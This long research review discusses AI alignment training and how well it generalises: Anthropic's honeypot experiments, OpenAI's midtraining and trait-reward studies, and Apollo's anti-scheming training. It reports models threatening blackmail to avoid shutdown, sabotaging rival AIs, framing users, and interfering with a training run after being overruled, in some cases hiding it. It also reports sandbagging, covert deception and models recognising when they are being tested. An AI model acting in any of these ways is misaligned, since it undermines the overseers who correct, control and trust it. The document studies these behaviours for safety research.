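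In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) fitted laws relating model size to the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target. For classifiers under attack, the computation needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grew as the 0.60 power of model size, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. In a separate pilot study, the exponent was 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions and −0.05 for truthfulness, while the results for sycophancy and a planted backdoor were inconclusive. These laws could help a developer budget for safety training, but they do not predict how much worse a model will do on fresh prompts than on its training prompts.

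A developer could try Gao's approach by saving versions of a model at several divergences from the starting model and having people grade their responses to fresh harmful prompts. The developer would then fit the curve to the early versions and use it to predict the failure rates of later ones. If failures were rare, the turning point would be hard to estimate, because at a failure rate of 1%, 1,000 graded responses per version would contain only about ten failures. The average gold score would be easier to fit, but it could keep rising even as rare dangerous responses became more common.

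## Anthropic's honeypot training: the test improves and wider behaviour does not

After its Claude models blackmailed people in simulated tests, Anthropic trained some of them on new scenarios that closely resembled those tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several sets of training data by scoring the resulting models on the original tests and on a much broader assessment. Training on the near-copies cut misbehaviour on the tests from 22% to about 1% but did not improve results on the broader assessment.

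### The blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios

A honeypot evaluation is a constructed scenario that gives a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave. In Anthropic's best-known example, the model handles email at a fictional company and has a goal, such as serving American interests. It learns from the emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model can accept the shutdown or threaten to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), a shorter account of the same research.

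Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes two further groups of handwritten scenarios. The model can advance goals such as gaining wealth or power by sabotaging a competing AI's research in one group, and by framing a user for serious crimes in the other. Kutasov and colleagues averaged the misbehaviour rate over all three groups. For the main comparisons they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, a mid-sized model that misbehaved in 22% of cases. Anthropic had pretrained it before publishing the blackmail scenario, so its pretraining data could not have included descriptions of the test.

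That 22% was probably a shift gap. Almost all of Anthropic's safety training data for the Claude 4 models consisted of chat conversations, whereas the honeypots require a model to act alone using software tools. Kutasov and colleagues think Sonnet 4 had not learned how to behave in such settings and relied on what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one version of the sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

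### The wider assessment

The broader test is an automated audit. An auditor model receives a short instruction describing a possible concern and investigates it by talking to the model under test. The auditor can play the user, invent the output of software tools, and rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a version of the audit with about 600 instructions, each used three times, for about 1,800 investigations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both auditor and judge. One of the more than 20 measures, called "misaligned behavior", covers both cooperation with harmful requests and harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative. Kutasov and colleagues used an older version of this audit.

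### Training on near-copies

Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of training scenarios with the same structure as the test. Each gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. They collected responses, used a judge model to remove any that showed misbehaviour, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest. The misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%, even though the training scenarios were very like the test. Filtering the responses with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well.

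A rough calculation suggests why the model learned so little from these examples. Anthropic produced the responses by sampling from the model and keeping the good ones. On a similar set of scenarios, Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time. If the filter removed only those cases, each remaining response was 1/0.89, or 1.12, times as likely under the filtered distribution as under the original model. That is a KL divergence of 0.12 nats over a transcript of about 3,000 tokens (word fragments). Nearly all of the training loss would have come from wording that the model already tended to produce, so the model could fit the transcripts closely while hardly changing how often it misbehaved.

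The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, which they removed before training. The best instructions were to oppose deception, work openly within established rules and leave final decisions to humans. The model still behaved well in every example, but it now discussed the ethical reasons for doing so instead of ignoring or briefly rejecting the harmful option. Training on these responses reduced the misbehaviour rate to about 3%. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the improvement did not come from having more examples. Enlarging the dataset from about 29 million to about 85 million tokens reduced the rate to about 1%.

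### Advice to users who face a dilemma

Another dataset, called "difficult advice", put the user, rather than the AI, in a dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or weakening oversight, and asked Claude what to do. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can approve a response. Claude declines to choose a new limit, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests ways to speed up approval. The examples give Claude itself no opportunity to blackmail or sabotage anyone.

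To create this dataset, Claude wrote scenarios based on sections of Anthropic's constitution, revised the prompts, and answered them under instructions to follow the constitution. It then reviewed each conversation against the relevant section and rewrote the answer to match that section more closely.

3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies. The table shows the rates for Sonnet 4.

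| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Near-copies, good conduct only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Without the final rewriting, the rate was 19%, only slightly better than with no additional training. Skipping the prompt revision instead gave a rate of 2%, within the margin of error of the full method. Advice about dilemmas therefore did little by itself, and most of the benefit came from the quality of the answers.

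Anthropic states that training on prompts very similar to the test did not improve performance on the wider assessment. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour there, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger sets of those prompts.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resemblance to the test, because the advice went through a rewriting stage that Kutasov and colleagues do not describe for the near-copies. Rewriting the near-copies might have improved their results on the wider assessment too. A cleaner experiment would rewrite both sets of answers the same way, train separate models on equal amounts of each set, and compare them.

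Other results support the idea that training can carry over to very different situations. Kutasov and colleagues wrote documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs that were not aimed at the honeypots. In a separate experiment that started from a pretrained model, training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers also added descriptions of unneeded software tools to ordinary chat exercises, and misbehaviour on the honeypots then fell somewhat faster during reinforcement learning.

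### The failure rate that is missing

Kutasov and colleagues report the rate on the honeypot test and the scores on the wider assessment, but not how often the fine-tuned models misbehaved when given their training prompts again, so the sampling gap is unknown. The filter made the example responses almost free of misbehaviour, but those responses are the training targets, and a regression residual measures how far the fitted model still is from its targets.

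The missing rate of misbehaviour on training prompts matters most for the 15% result. If that model also misbehaved on 14% of its training prompts, the gap would be only one percentage point. The model would have failed to learn the behaviour in its examples, and better responses would be a sensible remedy. If it never misbehaved on those prompts, the gap would be 15 points. The model would have learned something too specific to them, and more varied scenarios would make more sense. The success of the improved responses suggests, but doesn't prove, that poor learning was at least part of the problem.

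Anthropic trained the production model Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios and tested it on 100 synthetic honeypots from a distribution very similar to the one used in training. It misbehaved on none. If the prompts were independent, the 95% upper bound on its misbehaviour rate would be 3%. On about 52,000 prompts from the handwritten scenarios, it took deceptive actions twice. The larger sample gives a very precise estimate for those scenarios but little evidence about others, because all the prompts come from a few basic situations. Sonnet 4.5 also often recognised such scenarios as tests, so even these rates may not apply to similar situations in real use.

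The wider assessment is also hard to express as a shift gap because its results are average scores from a judge model, which cannot be subtracted from a misbehaviour rate. Even if the units matched, a larger gap would not show that training had made the model worse. Suppose a model fails on 22% of honeypots and 25% of more varied scenarios, a gap of 3 points. If training on near-copies of the honeypots reduced the first rate to 1% and left the second unchanged, the gap would grow to 24 points, even though the model would be no more likely to misbehave in either setting.

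### Why near-copies can hide a problem

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies is risky because it makes misalignment harder for them to detect without substantially reducing it. As a simplified example, suppose that half of a developer's models are broadly unsafe and misbehave on 22% of honeypots, while the other half are safe and misbehave on 1%. If the developer tested each model on 100 independent honeypots and rejected any with more than five failures, the test would separate the two groups almost perfectly.

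The developer then trains all the models on near-copies of the honeypots, and safe and unsafe models alike now misbehave on 1% of honeypots. Almost every model passes, but half of them are still unsafe. A pass was strong evidence of safety before this training, but now a model that passes is no more likely to be safe than one chosen at random.

A new test built the same way, like those that Recht and colleagues made for image classifiers, would not reveal this problem. The training scenarios share the test's structure, so a model could do equally well on another set with that structure. This is close to what Angulo and colleagues call distributional contamination. The developer needs a test whose scenarios differ in structure from the training data, as those in the automated audit do.

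The same score therefore means different things for the two 1% models in the table. One was trained on advice to users, which is very different from the honeypots, so it had to apply what it learned to a new kind of situation. The other was trained on near-copies of the honeypots, so its score may reflect only familiarity with the format.

Even so, the honeypots were not a fully held-out test for the advice model. Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants of their datasets, which they describe as one of the most important parts of the work, and used honeypot scores to compare them, so the winning dataset's score may be partly luck. The result on the wider assessment is therefore better evidence of general improvement, provided the researchers did not also use it to choose among the variants.

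Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak. In that case, the developer wants to change behaviour on that kind of prompt and can check the result with fresh examples of the same jailbreak, so the relevant gap is the sampling gap. But they see blackmail as a symptom of a broader failure, which training on blackmail-like scenarios might not fix.

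Anthropic has since changed its training, and says it never trained Opus 4.5 on prompts resembling honeypots but used data about users' dilemmas instead. It no longer treats the three honeypot evaluations as its main evidence about this kind of misbehaviour, because models so often recognise them as tests. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, said that evaluations in general now provide much weaker evidence, and that nobody knows how much weaker.

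In its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it expects evaluations that closely resemble training environments to be somewhat less predictive of behaviour in new circumstances. To limit this, it generated many test scenarios anew for each run, kept them out of training, and did not build near-copies of the public test sets it used. These precautions protect a test's ability to detect problems, but they do not show how much to correct its score.

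### Comparing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only production models that Anthropic trained on honeypot-like scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. They consider this consistent with their experiments on Sonnet 4.

The comparison is much weaker evidence than those experiments because Opus 4.5 is a larger and later model whose training differed in many other ways. Sonnet 4.5 did much better than earlier Claude models on the automated audit, including on every measure of clearly harmful autonomous action. Other changes in its training may explain that improvement, but the result shows that a model trained on near-copies can still become safer overall.

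Among the Claude models released before Opus 4.5, Haiku 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, even though Anthropic had trained it on honeypot-like scenarios. Opus 4.5 improved on that score significantly. The production models therefore fit the limited conclusion that models with near-perfect honeypot scores can still differ a lot in their other behaviour. They don't suggest that training on near-copies of the test causes wider misbehaviour.

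### Limits and later tests

All the experiments used one laboratory's models, data and constitution, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers might get different results. They worked mainly with small and mid-sized models. Anthropic has used the methods on every production model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but it has no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why the methods work, and do not claim that the methods would prevent reward hacking when the training tasks encourage it.

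Both tests also cover a finite set of scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for other scenarios in which models misbehave. Their team included a researcher from the UK AI Security Institute, but two of the five authors work at Anthropic, so the study is only partly independent.

In one of their scenarios, a model works as a research agent at an AI company. The team plans a training run that would remove another model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected out of concern for that model's welfare, and the project lead has overruled it. Opus 4.5, which had a perfect score on the original blackmail test, interfered with the run without permission in 8 of 20 attempts. Opus 4.6 did so in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. All four Opus models told the team what they had done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered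 in 19 attempts and concealed it in 11.

These rates are not estimates of a shift gap. With 20 attempts, the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 22% to 61%. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and developed this one partly by testing versions of it on Opus 4.5, which probably made that model's rate higher than it would be in a typical new scenario. Openly placing a training run on hold is also much less serious than blackmail. Still, the results show that a model can stop misbehaving on a well-known test and still override its operators in a new situation.

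The wider assessment also has a weakness, because Claude models often write the training data, conduct the audit and score the results. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later Anthropic assessment, points out that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. If Claude models tend to overlook the same kind of harm, training on answers that Claude has rewritten could raise the audit score without reducing that harm. One test would be to repeat the comparison between near-copies and advice, using auditors and judges from other companies. Anthropic already uses other developers' models in some audits, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges of Opus 4.5.

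## Two OpenAI studies of how far alignment training carries

Anthropic's experiments compared models on a familiar test and one broader assessment. Two 2026 OpenAI studies used many more tests, at what the researchers judged to be increasing distances from the training data. In one study, the benefit of training disappeared on unfamiliar tests, but in the other, training improved scores on 44 of 53.

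Both studies compare models with and without a particular kind of training, so they measure the effect of that training rather than the shift gap. As with Anthropic's near-copies, training that improves behaviour only on familiar prompts widens the gap without making the model worse anywhere.

### Midtraining on stories about AI

Midtraining comes between pretraining and post-training (the fine-tuning that turns the model into an assistant). The model still learns by predicting text, but developers choose the documents more carefully. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used both pretraining and midtraining to test whether models learn to misbehave from text about AI. They generated about 15 million documents, including news articles, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a choice and takes either the aligned or the misaligned action. They then trained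 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with these documents making up about 1% of the text.

The tests were multiple-choice questions with one aligned and one misaligned answer. The documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, but none of those in the 1,503 questions based on a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer.

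| Documents added | Scenarios covered by the documents | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |
| AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |

The benefit of good examples was 36 points on the covered scenarios and 34 on the others, so it carried over almost completely. The harm from bad examples was only 6 points and did not carry over. Two interventions with the same format and test questions can therefore differ in how much their effects carry over.

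OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) repeated the midtraining part of the experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AIs and another on the same number about badly behaved AIs. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training because it could have amplified or hidden the effect of the documents.

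On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the model trained on good documents did best, as expected, followed by the model trained on neither kind and then the model trained on bad documents. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and even smaller on the textbook questions.

The order did not hold in seven chat tests, which covered areas including blackmail, deception, sabotage of oversight and compliance with OpenAI's written rules for its models. Good and bad documents led to similar scores on five of them. Good documents led to a better score on the blackmail test, but bad documents led to a better score on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs involving people's long-term well-being. Both models trained on documents scored at least as well on every test as the model trained without them. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment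 a more prominent topic for the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

In the agentic tests, where the model works through a task in several steps, the three average scores did not differ significantly. The model trained on good documents did best on tests of colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, but worst on one that involved checking long documents. On the chat and agentic tests, reasoning training had a larger effect than the documents. It raised scores on every chat test except blackmail, even though none of its tasks concerned safety.

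### Rewarding beneficial traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded good behaviour directly. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested a trait in a domain, along with criteria for a good answer. In one conversation, an engineer wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before an important visit, which would mean updating their firmware while most are working. A good answer proposes a small, reversible trial instead of updating the whole fleet.

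The researchers replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations. They compared the resulting model with a baseline trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of computation, on only the usual data. On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then ran 53 evaluations that other teams had built independently, with different tasks and grading methods. The trained model did better on 44 of them and improved by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant.

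Three further training runs help to explain the improvement:

- **Health only.** The 5% consisted entirely of health conversations. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, by an average of 11.3 points across all 19. It avoided cheating on impossible programming tasks 40.0% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the baseline.
- **No health or science.** The model still made similar gains on health and mental-health evaluations.
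- **A different reward.** The model saw the same conversations as in the main experiment, but the researchers rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait rewards produced significant gains on seven.

The last run is strong evidence that the reward mattered, since the prompts were identical.

### Where the gains were small

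Nine of the 53 evaluations did not improve, and three became significantly worse. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not name those three. The health-only model also became significantly worse on one evaluation.

Part of the improvement came from the model refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, where refusing is often appropriate, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. When the researchers looked only at prompts that neither model had refused, scores still rose on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110.

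That average combines seven evaluations of the trained traits, where the average gain was 0.20, with 13 others, where it was 0.06. Scores rose by only 0.002 on an evaluation of scheming and fell by 0.003 on one for deception in the model's reasoning. Leaving out refusals may understate the benefit, because some were probably the right response. Even so, the effect was considerably smaller outside the training distribution.

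The gains were also smaller on data from real use. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used prompts from production traffic. The model improved on 14 of these, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. The published averages imply a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The production evaluations may have left less room for improvement, but a developer who relied on the overall average of 9.1 points could overestimate the gain in deployment.

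### Resistance to adverse steering

Jagadeesh and colleagues also added instructions to give poor medical guidance, then averaged the models' scores on five health and mental-health evaluations. The baseline's average fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while that of the model trained on traits fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Instructions to give careful medical guidance raised both models' scores by about the same amount, so the trained model had not stopped following such instructions altogether. Health was among the training domains, so this result does not show that the model would resist harmful instructions in domains it was not trained on.

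In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. A general misalignment score fell by 0.36 for the comparison model and by 0.08 for the model trained on traits. But the comparison model had not gone through any reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that long reinforcement learning of any kind might make a model harder to corrupt.

### What could explain the different results

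| | Midtraining study | Beneficial-traits study |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Predicting the text of documents | Rewarding the model's own answers |
| Timing | Before reasoning training | During reinforcement learning |
| Breadth of data | AIs facing a choice between aligned and misaligned actions | 15 traits in 12 domains |
| Comparison | No documents, or documents about bad AIs | Equal computation on the usual data |
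| Evaluation | Multiple choice, chat and agentic tests | 53 independent evaluations |
| Definition of distance | Researchers' judgement | Researchers' judgement |

The choice of tests is probably not the main reason. Both studies tested blackmail, scheming, deception in production traffic, compliance with OpenAI's rules and behaviour on impossible programming tasks, though not always with the same versions of the tests.

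Timing is a more plausible explanation, because the documents came before a long stage of training unrelated to alignment, whereas the trait rewards continued throughout reinforcement learning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews other midtraining experiments and finds mixed evidence on whether the effects persist through later training.

The training method could matter too. Rewards act directly on a model's conduct, whereas a model trained to predict stories about an honest AI must then apply the idea to its own conduct. The breadth of the training data seems less important, since training on health alone improved programming behaviour. Reinforcement learning is not essential for wide transfer, because training a model to predict the example answers in Anthropic's difficult-advice data also improved its behaviour in very different situations.

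OpenAI ran the trait experiment without first training the model on synthetic documents, so neither study shows whether the two methods reinforce each other. They might, because *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on documents about its intended values changed what it learned from later fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had been trained on different documents. To test whether the methods reinforce each other, OpenAI could train four versions of one base model, with the documents, the trait rewards, both, or neither, and give all four the same tests. To separate the effect of the method from that of the content, it would also need to turn the trait conversations into documents and train another model on those.

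### Was distance measured?

Neither study measured the distance between its training data and its tests. The midtraining study arranged its tests from multiple choice to chat to agentic tasks, but these also differ in format, length and difficulty. Jagadeesh and colleagues call their evaluations "progressively more out-of-distribution" in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), a shorter account of the traits study, but they don't give a scale.

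How similar a test seems to the training data does not predict the results well. Training on health conversations alone removed 31% of the baseline's shortfall from a perfect score on the test of cheating on programming tasks, but only 17% on the test of deception in chat, even though deception in chat seems closer to health conversations.

Jagadeesh and colleagues recognise that tests that look very different may depend on the same underlying tendency, such as honesty, which would make them close to the training data in the way that matters. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it can explain any result if researchers decide which tests were close only after seeing the scores. To forecast a shift gap, researchers need a measure of distance that they can calculate beforehand.

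*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested such a distance measure on harmful fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely. Before fine-tuning, the researchers averaged the model's activations across the training prompts. They defined a new prompt's distance as one minus the cosine similarity between its activations and that average. After fine-tuning, another model scored how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were.

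Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. The result is encouraging but probably overstates the correlation, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found that activations before fine-tuning partly predict alignment scores afterwards.

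The measure failed for small changes in wording. When Li and colleagues paraphrased prompts or added random tokens, the correlation was between −0.23 and +0.07. This matters for safety because attackers often succeed by rewording a request. Li and colleagues got correlations of 0.33 to 0.75 by fitting a direction in the activations to the fine-tuned model's own harmfulness scores, but that requires training and testing the model first.

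Format also affected how far the bad behaviour spread. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, even though the content stayed the same. Good behaviour may be equally sensitive to format, which would help explain why documents had little effect on agentic tasks. OpenAI could test this by measuring how far each of its 53 evaluations is from the trait conversations and checking whether the gains shrank with distance.

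### Attempts to forecast behaviour elsewhere

In-distribution scores alone have been poor predictors of behaviour elsewhere. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) notes that misalignment on questions like the training data does not track how far the misalignment generalises. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models and found an average rank correlation of 0.25 between the trait score and other alignment evaluations. The correlation reached 0.84 for one deception benchmark, so the trait score may help predict some failures. But with so few models and so many evaluations, the highest correlation is probably partly luck.

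In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead used the training data to predict, before fine-tuning, whether it would significantly increase a given failure, such as sycophancy, in a given model. In their best method, an AI agent reads the dataset and reports any harmful patterns. A second step scores how strongly and broadly those patterns push the model towards misbehaviour. A logistic regression then combines those scores with how common the failure usually is and how often the model already shows it.

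On new datasets and more capable models, this method had an AUC of 0.801. Leading language models that made the prediction directly scored 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The method predicts whether a failure will increase but not by how much, so it does not yet estimate a shift gap. Chen and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. They measured failures with multiple-choice questions, the format in which OpenAI's midtraining effect was clearest.

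Developers who sample from the conditions they care about do not need a distance measure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. They then compared the new model's failure rates in these simulations with its rates after release. When the rate of a type of failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. In those categories, the method was correct 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

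The predicted rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. It predicted 1.7 cases of one kind of reward hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how software tools responded. Changes in users' conversations mattered less and would alone have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold.

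Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, formalize the sampling approach. They treat each requirement on a model as a test distribution with a loss and an acceptable limit. The penalty for each requirement is the square of the amount by which the model's expected loss exceeds the limit, or zero if it does not. Their "mis-alignment gap" is the average penalty over all the requirements that matter, minus the average over those used in training. A developer can estimate the gap without measuring distance, but must draw new requirements at random from the full population.

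Their simplest guarantee requires

N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε²

new requirements to estimate the gap within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is about 3,500 requirements. With 53, the margin would be about 0.8 on a penalty that runs from 0 to 1. The formula is cautious, and a real estimate could be much closer. But OpenAI's 53 evaluations were not a random sample from any defined population, so the guarantee would not apply to them even if there were thousands.

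## Anti-scheming training: a small gap when the model may recognise the test

Even a random sample of unfamiliar tests shows only how a model behaves while someone is testing it. The result predicts behaviour in use if the model acts the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study in which models trained on one narrow kind of scenario almost never misbehaved in very different ones. Their behaviour also depended partly on whether they thought they were in a test.

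### Covert actions as a proxy for scheming

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that an AI's developers did not intend. A scheming AI would pursue these goals across many situations and know enough about its own circumstances to hide them. The researchers did not think the models of the time were capable of the most concerning forms of scheming, so they measured a simpler behaviour, covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as the deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information.

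The test scenarios were short, often five to ten steps, and gave a model a reason to deceive without telling it to. In one scenario, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had to judge whether a transcript of its own work showed sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. Under the instructions, a finding of sandbagging would prevent o3's release. In rare cases, o3 knowingly gave the false answer. In others, it answered honestly only because it had correctly worked out that its alignment was being tested.

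### Training from a written specification

The researchers trained o3 and the smaller o4-mini by deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall written rules and reason from them before acting. The rules in this study ban covert actions and strategic deception, require the model to report violations, and tell it to refuse and alert someone if it cannot comply. They allow no exceptions for unfamiliar situations. One of the researchers described the procedure in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*

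1. The researchers ran the model on training scenarios with the rules in its prompt and recorded its reasoning and actions.
2. They kept only the runs in which the model behaved well and cited the rules in its reasoning.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these runs with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it had to learn them.
4. They then used reinforcement learning on similar scenarios and rewarded only the actions. Rewarding the reasoning as well could have taught the model to write whatever pleased the grader.

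In every core training scenario, the model received a task and a rule, and could finish the task only by secretly breaking the rule. The right response was to decline and raise the problem openly. To discourage blanket refusal, the researchers added nearly identical scenarios in which the model could resolve the conflict honestly.

The 26 test evaluations contained more than 180 environments and covered sabotage, sandbagging, reward hacking and false reports, in settings that included software engineering, corporate work and game-theoretic problems. OpenAI says different researchers built them independently, using different methods. The separation between training and test data was not complete, since OpenAI and Apollo shared both sets with each other, and Apollo both built training environments and led the evaluations.

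### Results on unfamiliar tests

The table shows how often the models took covert actions in the test evaluations, and how often their reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated.

| | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions before training | 13% | 8.7% |
| Covert actions after training | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Mentions of evaluation before training | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Mentions of evaluation after training | 4.5% | 5.5% |

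Covert actions became about 30 times rarer. The speaker recalled that their rate on the training scenarios was at or close to zero. The measured increase from training to test, D − T, was therefore at most about 0.4 percentage points for o3, even though the test covered many kinds of deception that the training did not.

About six people spent several days reading the model's reasoning for every action that an environment had flagged, and they counted only unambiguous deception. The speaker estimated that a looser standard would roughly double all the rates, which would still leave both models below 1% after training.

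Some of the remaining failures were serious. Models sometimes reasoned as if they had never seen the rules, or cited a rule and broke it anyway. Very rarely, a model invented a principle, in one case citing the rule against deception as if that rule required lying.

To test whether the training would last, the researchers gave the trained o4-mini more reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, using over 100 times as much computation as the anti-scheming training. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, and the share of runs in which it cited the rules fell from 81.5% to 65.8%. In another experiment, they gave a copy of o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging a successor before applying the anti-scheming training. The training largely suppressed the goal, but when the researchers deliberately searched for exceptions, they still found cases in which the model pursued it covertly.

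Results were weaker on conversations closer to ordinary use. OpenAI's internal test of deception in chat uses realistic prompts, such as requests to improve code, where a model might claim to have done work it had not. Deception on this test fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a 55% reduction, compared with 97% on the scheming evaluations. OpenAI warns that the two tests use different methods and cannot be compared directly. It does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller, but suggests that the model's awareness of being evaluated may be one reason.

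### Two policies that pass the same tests

A model could learn never to deceive, or it could learn to be honest whenever a situation looks like a test of honesty. Both policies would carry over from training to new evaluations, but only the first would carry over to deployment.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, can therefore hide a gap. Suppose a model fails at a rate u when it doesn't suspect a test and at a lower rate v when it does. It suspects a test in a share a of the evaluation scenarios and a share b of otherwise similar situations in deployment. Then

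failure rate in deployment − failure rate on the evaluation = (a − b)(u − v)

With u = 10%, v = 0, a = 90% and b = 5%, the model fails on 1% of evaluation scenarios and 9.5% of real ones. If it recognises the training scenarios as often as the new evaluation scenarios, it fails on 1% of both. The measured shift gap is then zero, while the gap between evaluation and deployment is 8.5 percentage points. Adding more evaluation scenarios of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not reveal the 9.5% failure rate in deployment.

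The rates in the table show that explicit awareness cannot account for the whole improvement in either model. After training, o3 mentioned being evaluated in 4.5% of samples. Even if it would otherwise have acted covertly in all of those samples, its rate of covert actions would have been at most 4.9%, compared with 13% before training. The same calculation for o4-mini gives at most 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before training.

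No such limit applies to awareness that a model does not mention. The figures for explicit awareness are also conservative, because the researchers counted only clear statements about a test of alignment or honesty. They excluded remarks that the situation might be a simulation, since those could have meant something else.

### Experiments that changed awareness

To test whether awareness causes good behaviour, the researchers edited o3's reasoning. A correlation would not be enough, since the same scenario might be both easy to recognise and easy to handle. They first removed recognition of an evaluation from the reasoning, had the model continue, and resampled until no visible trace of awareness remained. Covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. They then inserted a passage of aware reasoning from another o3 transcript into reasoning with no sign of awareness, and covert actions fell from 24%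 to 18%.

Both changes support a causal effect, but its size is uncertain. Marius Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* suggests that deleting the visible reasoning may leave hidden awareness in place, in which case the 11-point increase would be an underestimate. Hobbhahn also suggests that the test is only one of several competing considerations for the model. The 24% rate is also well above o3's average, so the experiments probably used scenarios in which covert actions were unusually common. Apollo concludes only that awareness could explain part of the improvement from training.

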